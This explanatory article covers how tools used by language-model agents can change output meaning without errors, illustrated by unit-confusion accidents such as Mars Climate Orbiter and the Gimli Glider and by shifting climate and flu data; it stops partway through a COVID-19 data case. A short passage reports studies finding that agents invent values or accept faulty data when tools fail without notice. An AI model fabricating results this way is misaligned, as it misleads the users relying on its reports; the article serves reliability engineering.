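# How to notice when a tool silently changes what it returns

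## What a silent change is and why error messages cannot reveal it

A silent change alters what a software tool's output means, or how the tool produces it, while every call still succeeds and every answer keeps its expected form. For example, a weather service might switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice, or a sales database might start leaving cancelled orders out of its totals. Such changes can mislead anyone who relies on the numbers, but they are a particular problem for language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what tools to use and what to do with the answers. An agent adjusts to an unfamiliar tool largely by reading its error messages, and a silent change produces none.

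### Agents, tools and the code between them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act between pieces of text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results. A tool is any function that a developer offers to the model, such as one that looks up the weather or refunds an order. It usually calls an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another.

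The harness, the ordinary code around the model, runs the tools that the model calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the sequence. The application first sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The application's code executes the call and sends back the output, and the model then writes its answer or makes another call.

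The harness also passes on each tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a request or response. Kearns (2026) notes in *MCP in production* that the model picks a tool from its name, description and schema. The harness can also use the schema to check automatically that a response has the right fields and that numeric fields contain numbers.

Agents now reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. The project behind it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server responds to one kind of request by listing its tools and their schemas, and to another by running a tool and returning the result, with a flag that marks errors.

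A strict schema can still leave out what a number means. The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), includes a sample weather tool whose temperature field has the type "number". The unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's description, which is prose for a reader. The sample response gives 22.5. If the server switched to Fahrenheit, it would return 72.5 for the same temperature, and the schema check would still pass because 72.5 is also a number.

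The protocol lets a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes, but it has no such notice for when the same tools start returning different numbers. A tool call also doesn't identify the version of the code that will answer it. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that a call carries only a name and arguments, and they found released MCP servers whose defaults differ between versions.

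### Four kinds of silent change

Suppose an online shop's agent looks up parcels with a tool that has two functions. `get_parcel(id)` returns a parcel's status and weight, and `count_parcels(filters)` counts the parcels that match conditions such as a month or a status. The schema declares the weight as a number and the count as a whole number. At the start, weights are in kilograms, include the packaging and come from the carrier's scales. A count with no status filter includes parcels of every status. Parcel P-1042 weighs 2.40 kg, and the shop sent 1,240 parcels in October, of which 62 came back.

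The tool can then change in four ways. Each row of the table starts again from the original tool.

| Change | Request | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units: weight moves from kilograms to pounds | `get_parcel("P-1042")` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 2.40}` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 5.29}` |
| Defaults: a count with no status given stops including returned parcels | `count_parcels({"month": "2026-10"})` | `{"count": 1240}` | `{"count": 1178}` |
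| Meaning: weight changes from gross (with packaging) to net (contents only) | `get_parcel("P-1042")` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 2.40}` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 2.15}` |
| Data source: weights come from sellers' declarations instead of the carrier's scales | `get_parcel("P-1042")` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 2.40}` | `{"status": "delivered", "weight": 2.50}` |

All eight responses are valid under the same schema, and none looks odd for a parcel or a month's trade.

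The four kinds of change differ in how they can be undone. After the change of units, the tool still reports the same quantity, and dividing by 2.205 recovers the old number for every parcel. After the change of defaults, the same request has a different meaning, but the agent can get the old answer by asking for each status explicitly. The change from gross to net can't be undone with a single factor, because packaging differs from parcel to parcel. The change of source is the most awkward. The field still holds a gross weight in kilograms, but the weight now comes from sellers, who may round up, guess or understate it. If a seller has a good scale, the number might not change at all.

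These kinds of change overlap. A new data source often uses a slightly different definition, and a new default can change what a count means. The division is still useful because, as later sections show, a check that catches one kind can miss another.

Real software routinely changes in these ways. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of repair tasks from 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. It separates loud breakages, such as a removed function that raises an error, from quiet ones, where every call succeeds but the result changes. In one quiet example, the default size of a memory buffer grows eightfold, which changes how a program splits every file it uploads. In another, the function `sum()` becomes more accurate, so its results no longer match the totals already stored in a ledger.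 That change is an improvement, so a silent change isn't necessarily a mistake by the people who run the tool. Silent changes can also be publicly documented. Every change in the paper came from published release notes, but these help only if somebody reads them and connects them to the calls a program makes.

### Silent failures that were there from the start

Silent failure is the broader term for any response that reports success but does not correctly answer the request, whether the fault is new or has always been there. If `count_parcels` had never included returned parcels, and its documentation had never mentioned the omission, an agent asking for October's total would still be off by 62. A silent change causes silent failures for anyone who still relies on the old behaviour, but a user who wanted net weights all along would be better off after the third change.

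In *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) define a silent failure by three conditions: the call appears to succeed; the returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task; and nobody adequately discloses the limitation to the agent or user. In their example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". They audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases by hand, 52 of them in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects an API to an agent. Because they chose tools with documented candidate problems, the 91 cases are better evidence of where such failures occur than of how common they are.

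In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) come closer to measuring how often APIs fail silently. They sent 15 public research APIs slightly wrong requests of the kind an agent might make, and 11 answered at least one with a success status and a wrong result. Most often the API ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything in the database, which made some counts up to 691 times too large.

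The same checks mostly work for both old faults and new ones. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) queried a commercial people-search service with filters for seniority and employer size. The seniority "vp" with the size range "51,200" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" with the same range returned 0. With "vp" and the range written as "51-200", the service returned 160,884, the same number as with no range, so it must have ignored the hyphenated range. Every response carried HTTP 200, the web's code for success. The matching counts reveal the fault whether the service had always ignored such ranges or had started the day before. The exception is any check that compares a tool's results with its own past results, which would miss a fault that had always been there.

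### How an agent learns from an error

An explicit error is a failure that the tool announces, such as an error code, a timeout or a rejected parameter. Agents handle these fairly well, and the protocol's designers have built on that. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a design proposal that the project has since accepted, works through the case of a flight-booking tool. Its schema can require that a departure date has the form of a date, but cannot require that the date lies in the future, so the tool's own code has to check that. Adaptation then runs as follows:

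1. The model calls the tool with a date in the past.
2. The tool rejects the call, and the harness puts the error text, with the reason and the current date, into the model's context.
3. The model works out a new date from that text.
4. The model sends the corrected call, and the booking goes through.

The process depends on the second step, in which the error reaches the model. The proposal reports that when an error stopped at the client software instead, the coding tool Cursor typically sent the same wrong request three times.

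Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how much this kind of repair can recover. They renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added distracting tools, then had a validator check each call and give the model a structured list of what was wrong. The model recovered 19 of the 22 failures that the altered interfaces had caused on the first benchmark, and 33 of 45 on the second. In a separate comparison on the first benchmark, a second attempt without the error report raised accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.7%, while the full repair raised it to 81.3%, so most of the improvement came from the content of the report.

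Those results do not apply to silent changes, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not suggest otherwise. They assume throughout that the tool's meaning stays fixed, and their repair step runs only when the validator flags a call. Even in that setting, two of the 22 failures on the first benchmark were validly formed calls with the wrong content, which never reached the repair step.

If the parcel tool had renamed `weight` to `weight_lb` when it moved to pounds, a harness that checks responses against the old schema would have reported a missing field, and the model could have read the new name and converted the value. Because the tool kept the old name, the harness reports no error and nothing prompts the model to correct the value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for an agent accepting faulty data on first contact, before any retry. According to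 *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents report a tool failure honestly when they are told about it, and invented values come largely from cases where the input contains no explicit notice of failure. Agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem but only 58.8% of well-formed wrong values.

### Why successful calls carry no information

It is tempting to think that a long run of successful calls must count for something. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact amount. Let C be the event that the tool has silently changed and S the event that a call returns a success status and a well-formed response. In terms of odds,

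```
P(C | S) / P(not C | S)  =  [ P(S | C) / P(S | not C) ]  ×  [ P(C) / P(not C) ]
```

The last factor is the odds, before the call, that the tool has changed. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is if the tool has changed than if it has not. By definition, a silent change doesn't affect how often calls succeed. If 99% of calls succeed in both cases, the ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so each success multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. Someone who gives a 5% chance that the parcel tool has changed its units should still give 5% after a thousand successful calls. An occasional timeout doesn't change the odds either, because timeouts are also equally common in both cases.

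A loud change, by contrast, might make 90% of calls fail, when normally 1% do. One error then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01 = 90 and raises the probability of a loud change from 5% to 83%. One success has a ratio of 0.10/0.99, about 0.1, and lowers the probability from 5% to 0.5%. Successful calls are therefore good evidence that a tool has not broken loudly, which may be why people easily mistake them for evidence that nothing has changed.

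The argument covers the success status and the form of the response, but the value inside can also carry some information. Suppose that parcel weights follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 2 kg and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. A reading of 5.29 is then about 1.6 times as probable if the tool has switched to pounds, which raises a 5% suspicion to just under 8%. A reading of 2.15 is 0.99 times as probable if the tool has switched from gross to net weight, assuming packaging typically makes up about a tenth of the weight. Even these small updates require knowing the usual spread of weights. Sending the same request again adds no information, since the tool returns the same number.

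Dip and colleagues planted silent faults in test services and tried several detectors, which allows a rough comparison with practice. One detector used automatic rules learned from clean responses and made no further queries. It flagged 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one, a ratio of about 0.6, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that there was no fault. Another detector made extra, related queries to the same API and had a language model judge the results. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones, a ratio of about 6. If the probability of a fault starts at 5%, one such flag raises it to about 24%. The exact ratios depend on the faults that Dip and colleagues chose to plant, but the extra queries are what made the alarm useful.

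Detecting a silent change therefore requires information beyond the response itself. This can be a written specification of what the tool should return, a unit or definition attached to the value, a request whose correct answer is already known, a related request whose result must be consistent with the first, an independent source for the same quantity, or a record of what the tool returned before.

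## Accidents caused by numbers that were read in the wrong unit or sense

Engineers faced this problem long before there were agents. In each of the four accidents below, one person, program or machine passed a number to another, which interpreted it in the wrong unit or sense. Official inquiries left an unusually full record of who saw the number, what they thought it was and what they did about any doubts.

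### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. The misread number was the impulse (force multiplied by time) of small thruster firings. The spacecraft kept its orientation with spinning wheels, which gradually built up momentum, and it fired thrusters from time to time to unload them. Each firing also nudged it slightly off course. A ground program calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used to work out the trajectory.

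According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a thruster firing with an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1.00. The navigation software read this as 1.00 newton-second, less than a quarter of its true value.

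A type system that rejects mixed units might have stopped this, but the two teams exchanged ordinary numbers in a file. In the first months of the flight, the files also had format errors and wrong attitude data, so the navigators couldn't use them and relied on emails from the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Engineers spent four months fixing these visible faults, but the wrong unit remained. NASA's board also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end against its specification.

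Each error was small, but the firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. This was because sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array, and engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have cancelled the effect but hadn't told the navigators. The errors were hard to detect because the navigators could observe a firing directly only through the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which shows motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The thrust also acted at right angles to the flight path, and the accumulated error left the orbiter on a path closer to Mars than the navigators had calculated.

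The navigators did notice that something was wrong. Within a week of starting to use the repaired files, in April 1999, they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings. They were also calculating the trajectory in three ways: from Doppler and distance measurements together, from Doppler alone and from distance alone. The Doppler-only results consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars. As it approached, the estimates of its lowest altitude on the first pass fell:

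| When the navigators made the estimate | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Planning the last course correction, 8 September | 226 km (the target) |
| In the week after that correction | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before entering orbit | 110 km |
| After the loss, with the unit corrected | 57 km |

The spacecraft could survive at altitudes down to about 80 km, so every estimate before the loss was above the limit, even though the last was less than half the target altitude. The team discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one, and the sequence already running on board left no time for it. The navigators had reported the discrepancies by email rather than through the project's formal anomaly system. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies four days after the loss, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later.

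The navigators could also have compared the file with a second source. The spacecraft's own software calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but they did not learn this until long after launch.

The board wrote its first recommendations for Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land that December. It wanted the project to check units throughout, audit all data passing between the two teams against the specification, and compare the main navigation method with others. It also told managers to let staff press a concern until somebody resolved it. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, its director, Edward Stone, also emphasized the laboratory's inability to recognize and correct a simple error.

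### Air Canada Flight 143, 1983

On 23 July 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. Both engines stopped. The captain, Robert Pearson, who also flew gliders, landed the plane on a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone on board survived.

The fueller in Montreal gave the crew the number 1.77. Canadian suppliers sold aviation fuel by the litre, but pilots need its weight, and a litre of jet fuel weighs about 1.77 pounds. The figure was right for every other type of aircraft in Air Canada's fleet. The 767, however, was the airline's first type to measure fuel in kilograms, and a litre weighs only about 0.8 kg. The airline and its fuellers called the figure "specific gravity", which properly means density relative to water and has no unit. The crew assumed it converted litres to kilograms.

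On a normal day nobody would have needed the factor, because the cockpit gauges show the weight directly. That day the gauges were blank, so the ground crew measured the depth of the fuel with sticks, and they and the pilots converted the readings by hand. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed the sum:

| Step | What the crew probably calculated | Correct calculation |
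|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add, to reach 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Volume to pump | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,917 litres | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 = 20,036 litres |

The crew confused pounds with kilograms, the same mistake as misreading the parcel tool after its change to pounds. A kilogram is only 2.2 pounds, but the crew ordered about a quarter of the fuel they needed because they used the wrong conversion factor twice. They overestimated the weight of the fuel already on board, then converted the weight they still needed into too few litres.

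The fueller rounded the order up to 5,000 litres, which brought the total to 12,682 litres. Multiplying that by 1.77 gives 22,447, just above the target. Anyone who repeated the conversion with the same factor would have found the load sufficient, although the fuel really weighed about 10,200 kg. Pearson checked the figures with his flight computer and correctly found no arithmetic error. In Ottawa, the ground crew measured again and found 11,430 litres in the tanks. The fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78, which gave a little over 20,000, roughly what the pilots expected after the first leg.

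There were several chances to catch the error. The airline's flight operations manual gave a specific gravity of 0.80 for this fuel and a formula that ended by dividing pounds by 2.2. One of the technicians, Jean Ouellet, suspected that the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. In Edmonton that morning, another captain had converted the figure correctly because he knew from experience that the factor should be about 0.8. The airline's rules also forbade taking off with all the fuel gauges blank, but Pearson wrongly believed that the aircraft had already been flying in that state and that maintenance staff had cleared it.

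Lockwood rejected the popular explanation, a "metric mix-up", as "simplistic and inaccurate". On older aircraft of this size, a third crew member looked after the fuel. When Air Canada introduced the 767 with two pilots, it neither assigned the fuel calculation to anyone else nor trained anyone to do it. The correction is fair, but Lockwood also called the wrong conversion factor the most significant weakness in the fuelling procedures. The wrong factor mattered mainly because the fuel gauges were blank, though the right one would have got the aircraft to Edmonton even without working gauges.

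By the time of Lockwood's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* (1985), Air Canada had printed charts for converting stick readings directly to kilograms. It had also required pilots and ground crew to calculate the load separately and compare results. On the fuel slip, "specific gravity" had been replaced by "fuel weight conversion factor", a better name that still omits the unit. Lockwood's first recommendation was to use a single standard of measurement across the fleet. He favoured metric units but thought it more important to have only one system.

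### Ariane 5 Flight 501, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its main computer steered using data from an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to this unit, which shut down and sent diagnostic data about its own failure. The main computer read part of that data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system as designed.

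The unit had shut down because of another number, a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The unit's software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an error, and the specification required the processor to stop after any such error.

Unlike the other three, this accident began with an explicit error. The unit detected its own fault, and the main computer was programmed to switch to the backup when that happened. But the backup ran the same software on the same measurements and had failed for the same reason one data cycle earlier, at most 72 milliseconds before. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which an identical spare makes sense, but had made no comparable provision for a design error that both units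 shared.

The flight itself gave no useful warning. The signs were in the design documents:

- The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.
- The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running because, on earlier Arianes, this had allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.
- Engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four of them. They left the other three alone, partly to limit the load on the processor, on the reasoning that those values either had a physical limit or a large safety margin.
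- The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the unit.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory data and reproduced the failure. The board concluded that this test could have been done beforehand. It recommended testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible, putting the trajectory into the specifications, and listing every assumption the code makes about the values it receives. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. That makes sense for a rocket, which can't pause to ask for help, but unlabelled estimates might be worse than no data for a system that can.

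### Air Inter Flight 148, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The usual explanation is that the captain tried to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead. Pilots used the same control and display for both settings, and a separate mode setting determined whether the number was an angle or a speed. The display showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "33".

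The flight's numbers fit that explanation. At a ground speed of 137 knots, or about 13,900 feet a minute, a 3.3-degree slope means losing 13,900 × tan 3.3° ≈ 800 feet a minute. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an account by the German computing research group RVS, gives the same figure as the normal rate for this approach. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute. At that rate, it takes about 43 seconds to descend from 5,000 feet, where the aircraft started, to 2,620 feet, where it hit the mountain. It should still have been at 4,300 feet at that point.

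Both settings were valid, so the autopilot would accept either. The crew could have seen the missing decimal point and the instruments showing altitude and rate of descent, but they had little time and other worries. They had planned to approach from the opposite direction and then circle round to land, but changed that plan late. Adenot and Nehme, in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, interpret the cockpit transcript as showing more concern with heading than with altitude or speed.

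The inquiry treated the misread setting only as a possibility. In the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report of the Commission of Investigation* (1993), the commission considered flight paths that the crew had commanded and ones that they had not, then reconstructed what it called the most probable scenario. In its conclusions, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission did not rule out a failure of the autopilot's control unit and found that the design of the controls "could have contributed". If the captain did make the setting, it isn't clear how he came to do so. Adenot and Nehme suggest that he forgot to change the mode, or that he wanted vertical speed and dialled 3.3 automatically because he had that figure from the approach briefing.

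Seven weeks before the crash, the same captain had reported that another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet a minute, and neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain it. That aircraft was in a different autopilot mode, so the episode provides little direct evidence about the Strasbourg crash. A confusion of modes seems the most likely cause of the crash, but many retellings state it with more confidence than the commission did.

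The commission made recommendations on the design and certification of the controls, and on ground-proximity warning systems, which can alert a crew to rising terrain regardless of the autopilot settings.

### What the accidents share and where they differ

In three of the cases the reading was off by a factor of about four: 4.45 for the thruster impulse, 4.1 for the litres of fuel and 4.1 for the rate of descent. The similarity is a coincidence. An error of that size was enough to bring down an aircraft or lose a spacecraft, yet the wrong number did not look absurd by itself.

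Several safeguards looked like independent confirmation but relied on the same faulty assumption they were meant to test. These included Pearson's check of the arithmetic, the second measurement in Ottawa and Ariane's backup unit. The information that could have exposed the errors came from other sources, such as the Doppler-only trajectories, the spacecraft's own velocity data or the figure of 0.80 in the flight manual.

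The Mars navigators had five months to catch the error and did notice a discrepancy, but had difficulty tracing it to its cause. The Air Inter crew had well under a minute to catch theirs, and no one could have intervened on the Ariane flight.

The values in the Mars Climate Orbiter file were never in the unit that its specification required, so comparing new files with old ones would not have revealed the error. If the usual account of the Air Inter crash is right, nothing had changed there either, because the digits on the panel had always had two possible meanings.

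In the other two cases, the change was on the receiving side. The fueller in Montreal gave the kind of figure that fuellers had long given Air Canada, but the airline had bought an aircraft that needed a different kind. The inertial unit ran its Ariane 4 software on a rocket with a different trajectory. Someone who monitored only the fueller or only the software would have seen no change. Of the four cases, Ariane came closest to a silent change in its last seconds, when a channel that had carried flight data began to carry diagnostics and the main computer kept reading it as flight data.

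## Data sources that changed and misled the people relying on them

A wrong figure in a table of statistics can stay there for decades, whereas a misread number that makes an aircraft run out of fuel is discovered at once. In each of the five cases below, the data behind a familiar series of numbers changed, but people kept reading the series as one continuous record.

### The drop in sea temperatures in 1945

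Records of the Earth's average surface temperature used to show an abrupt fall of about 0.3°C in 1945. These records depend heavily on water temperatures measured by ships' crews, because oceans cover most of the planet. Climate scientists had attributed the slight mid-century cooling to physical causes, such as sulphate pollution and heat exchange between air and sea. Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues argued that the 1945 fall, a prominent part of that cooling, came from the measurements (*A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature*, 2008).

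During the Second World War, most sea temperature readings came from American ships, whose crews usually measured engine-cooling water that the heat of the engine room had slightly warmed. In the summer of 1945, British ships resumed measuring. Their crews hauled up seawater in uninsulated buckets, where evaporation cooled it. Climate Audit (2008), a blog that disputes much mainstream climate research, quotes these figures from Thompson's paper: American ships supplied about 80% of the readings from January 1942 to August 1945 but only about 30% from then until 1949, while the British share rose from about 5% to about 50%. The readings were still sea temperatures in degrees, and the standard logbooks didn't record how crews had taken them.

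Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting Observational Biases in Sea Surface Temperature Observations Removes Anomalous Warmth*, later separated the two methods. They compared the average for 1941–45 with the average for the five years before and the five years after. With all readings together, the war years were 0.41°C warmer. With buckets alone the difference was 0.18°C, and with engine intakes alone it was 0.08°C. Most of the apparent warmth therefore came from switching between methods. If a share p of the readings comes from engine intakes, which average E degrees, and the rest from buckets, which average B, then

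```
average reading        =  p × E  +  (1 − p) × B
change in the average  =  (change in p) × (E − B)
```

when E and B stay the same. Chan and Huybers found that engine readings were 0.52°C warmer than bucket readings on average. Among the readings whose method they could identify, the engine share was about 36% in the surrounding years and 89% during the war. The average would then rise by 0.53 × 0.52 ≈ 0.28°C at the start of the war and fall by as much at the end, even if the ocean stayed at the same temperature. This is a rough figure, because the method behind many of the readings is unknown.

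Thompson and colleagues found the break by removing known natural variation, such as the effect of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. This made the fall in 1945 stand out more sharply. Skeptical Science's *A new twist on mid-century cooling* describes two further clues. Most of the other large drops in the record followed volcanic eruptions, but there was no such eruption in 1945. The fall also appeared only in sea temperatures, not in land temperatures.

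Scientists already knew that buckets gave cold readings and had corrected for it, but only up to 1942. The correction's designers had assumed that the mix of measurement methods stayed about the same afterwards, according to Kennedy, Rayner and colleagues in *Reassessing biases and other uncertainties in sea-surface temperature observations measured in situ*. Thompson and colleagues called the break "previously overlooked". This annoyed Steve McIntyre, the author of Climate Audit, who had criticized the assumption in March 2007 and sketched a similar wartime switch. Gavin (2008), in *Of buckets and blogs*, a post on a site run by climate scientists, pointed out that specialists had also suspected problems with the post-war data for years. By that account, Thompson's team added evidence that the problem visibly affected the global record.

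In 2011, Kennedy and colleagues published a corrected record that replaced the sharp fall with a slight cooling from 1940 to 1975 and left the century's overall warming broadly unchanged. But the next major version of the record, from Britain's Met Office, again made the war years look too warm. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, traced this to the assumption about how much engine rooms warmed the readings. The Met Office expresses its uncertainty by calculating 200 versions of the record with different assumptions, and for the war years it had allowed this warming to be anything from 0 to 0.5°C. Sandford and Rayner raised the lower limit to 0.2°C, which, together with another correction, cut the number of versions with unexplained wartime warmth from 106 to 31. They chose the new limit because it gave wartime temperatures close to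 Chan and Huybers's estimates, so the better agreement isn't independent evidence that the limit is right.

### Japanese ship records without their decimals

The other correction in that update concerned the Kobe Collection, an archive of Japanese ship observations. Sandford and Rayner corrected two batches of it, with readings from 1933 to 1961. In the larger batch, crews had probably read their thermometers to a tenth of a degree, but the people who put the readings on punched cards dropped the tenths. A reading of 18.7°C became 18°C. If all ten final digits are equally common, the average loss is

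```
(0.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + ... + 0.9) / 10  =  0.45°C
```

The number on the card was still a plausible sea temperature in the right unit, but its decimals had been cut off. This makes every reading too low or leaves it unchanged, so averaging more readings doesn't remove the error. Whole degrees might look like the result of rounding to the nearest degree, which makes individual readings less exact but leaves their average about right.

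The smaller batch, from 1953 to 1961, had a different fault. Its sea temperatures were calculated from the air temperature, in whole degrees, and the difference between air and sea, in half degrees. The calculation dropped any remaining half degree, which made the results on average 0.25°C too low where the sea was warmer than the air and 0.25°C too high where it was colder. Sandford and Rayner therefore added 0.25°C where the sea was warmer and subtracted it where the sea was colder. A single correction for the whole collection would have been wrong for many of the readings.

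Japanese ships supplied a large share of the world's sea temperature readings in the 1930s, especially in the North Pacific. Restoring the lost tenths of a degree raised the calculated global average for 1930 to 1941 by about 0.1°C. The smaller batch had no noticeable effect on the global average.

Researchers found the error by comparing ships that had passed near each other. Chan and Huybers' version of this method pairs readings from different groups of ships taken within 300 km and two days of each other, subtracts the difference expected from the place and date, and estimates how warm or cold each group reads relative to the others. An earlier study by the two researchers found that the Kobe readings were about 0.4°C too cold, and Chan et al. (2019) connected this to the missing decimals.

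The explanation had been available all along. The manual for the larger batch states that tenths "are dropped", and a 1989 Met Office note described the faulty calculation in the smaller one. The Met Office did not correct its own temperature record for either problem until 2026. Sandford and Rayner ran a simple check on the international archive and found that only these two batches contained nothing but whole numbers. Anyone with a reason to look could have run the same check earlier.

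### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu levels from Google searches. The original version used 45 search queries whose popularity had risen and fallen with official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Those figures give the share of doctor visits that involve a flu-like illness. They come out six days after each week ends, while Google's estimates were ready as soon as the week ended.

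In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends' estimates were far too high. *When Google got flu wrong*, a news article in *Nature*, reported that Google's estimate for the Christmas peak was almost double the CDC's. For the week of 13 January 2013, Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC 4.52%, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*. The service still published a percentage every week in the usual form, and only comparison with the CDC's figures showed that it was wrong.

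Google concluded that its flu estimates were too high because heavy media coverage of a severe flu season had prompted extra searches. A 2014 critique in *Science* found this explanation insufficient, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, a period that began well before that season. Earlier flu scares in the media had not caused such long-lasting errors.

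The critics suspected Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. If Google suggests "flu treatment" to everyone who types "flu", searches for treatments rise even when the number of sick people does not, and the model would count the extra searches as extra illness. Searches for treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors.

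The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Google never published the 45 queries, so the critics had to look for searches whose patterns resembled the service's output. News coverage might also have led worried people to search for treatments. The timing of the new suggestions fits, but Google announced 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012, so an investigator could find some change close to almost any date.

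The critics also noted that Google's engineers had originally chosen their queries by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they follow the same seasons as flu. The engineers had removed searches about high-school basketball, for example, which is also played in winter. A model built this way could fail even if the search engine never changed. This weakness and changes to the search engine may both have contributed to the errors, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each did.

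In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) accepted that the errors in Google's flu estimates were real but argued that critics had exaggerated them. The 2014 critique, which they call the most comprehensive and commonly cited study of the errors, compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which take weeks to complete because some doctors report late. Officials who need to act immediately have only the CDC's preliminary figures, which also contain errors.

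Kandula and Shaman found that the average squared error of Google's estimates was 33 times that of the preliminary figures in 2012–13 and 2.5 times in the other seasons. They then trained a statistical model to correct each new estimate from recent Google and CDC figures. This cut the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, which shows that Google could have removed much of the error without knowing its cause.

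Google changed its search engine to help people search, much as companies update hosted language models without changing their names. Google Flu Trends used those searches to measure flu, so any change that altered what people searched for could also alter the measurement.

### The missing COVID-19 cases in England

In autumn 2020, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, collected positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories and published a daily total. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the *Guardian*'s explanation of why cases were missing from that total. A laboratory sent its results as a CSV file, a plain list of values that can be any length. The agency loaded the file into Microsoft Excel, which holds at most 1,048,576 rows, or 65,536 in older versions, and Excel cut off any rows beyond the limit.

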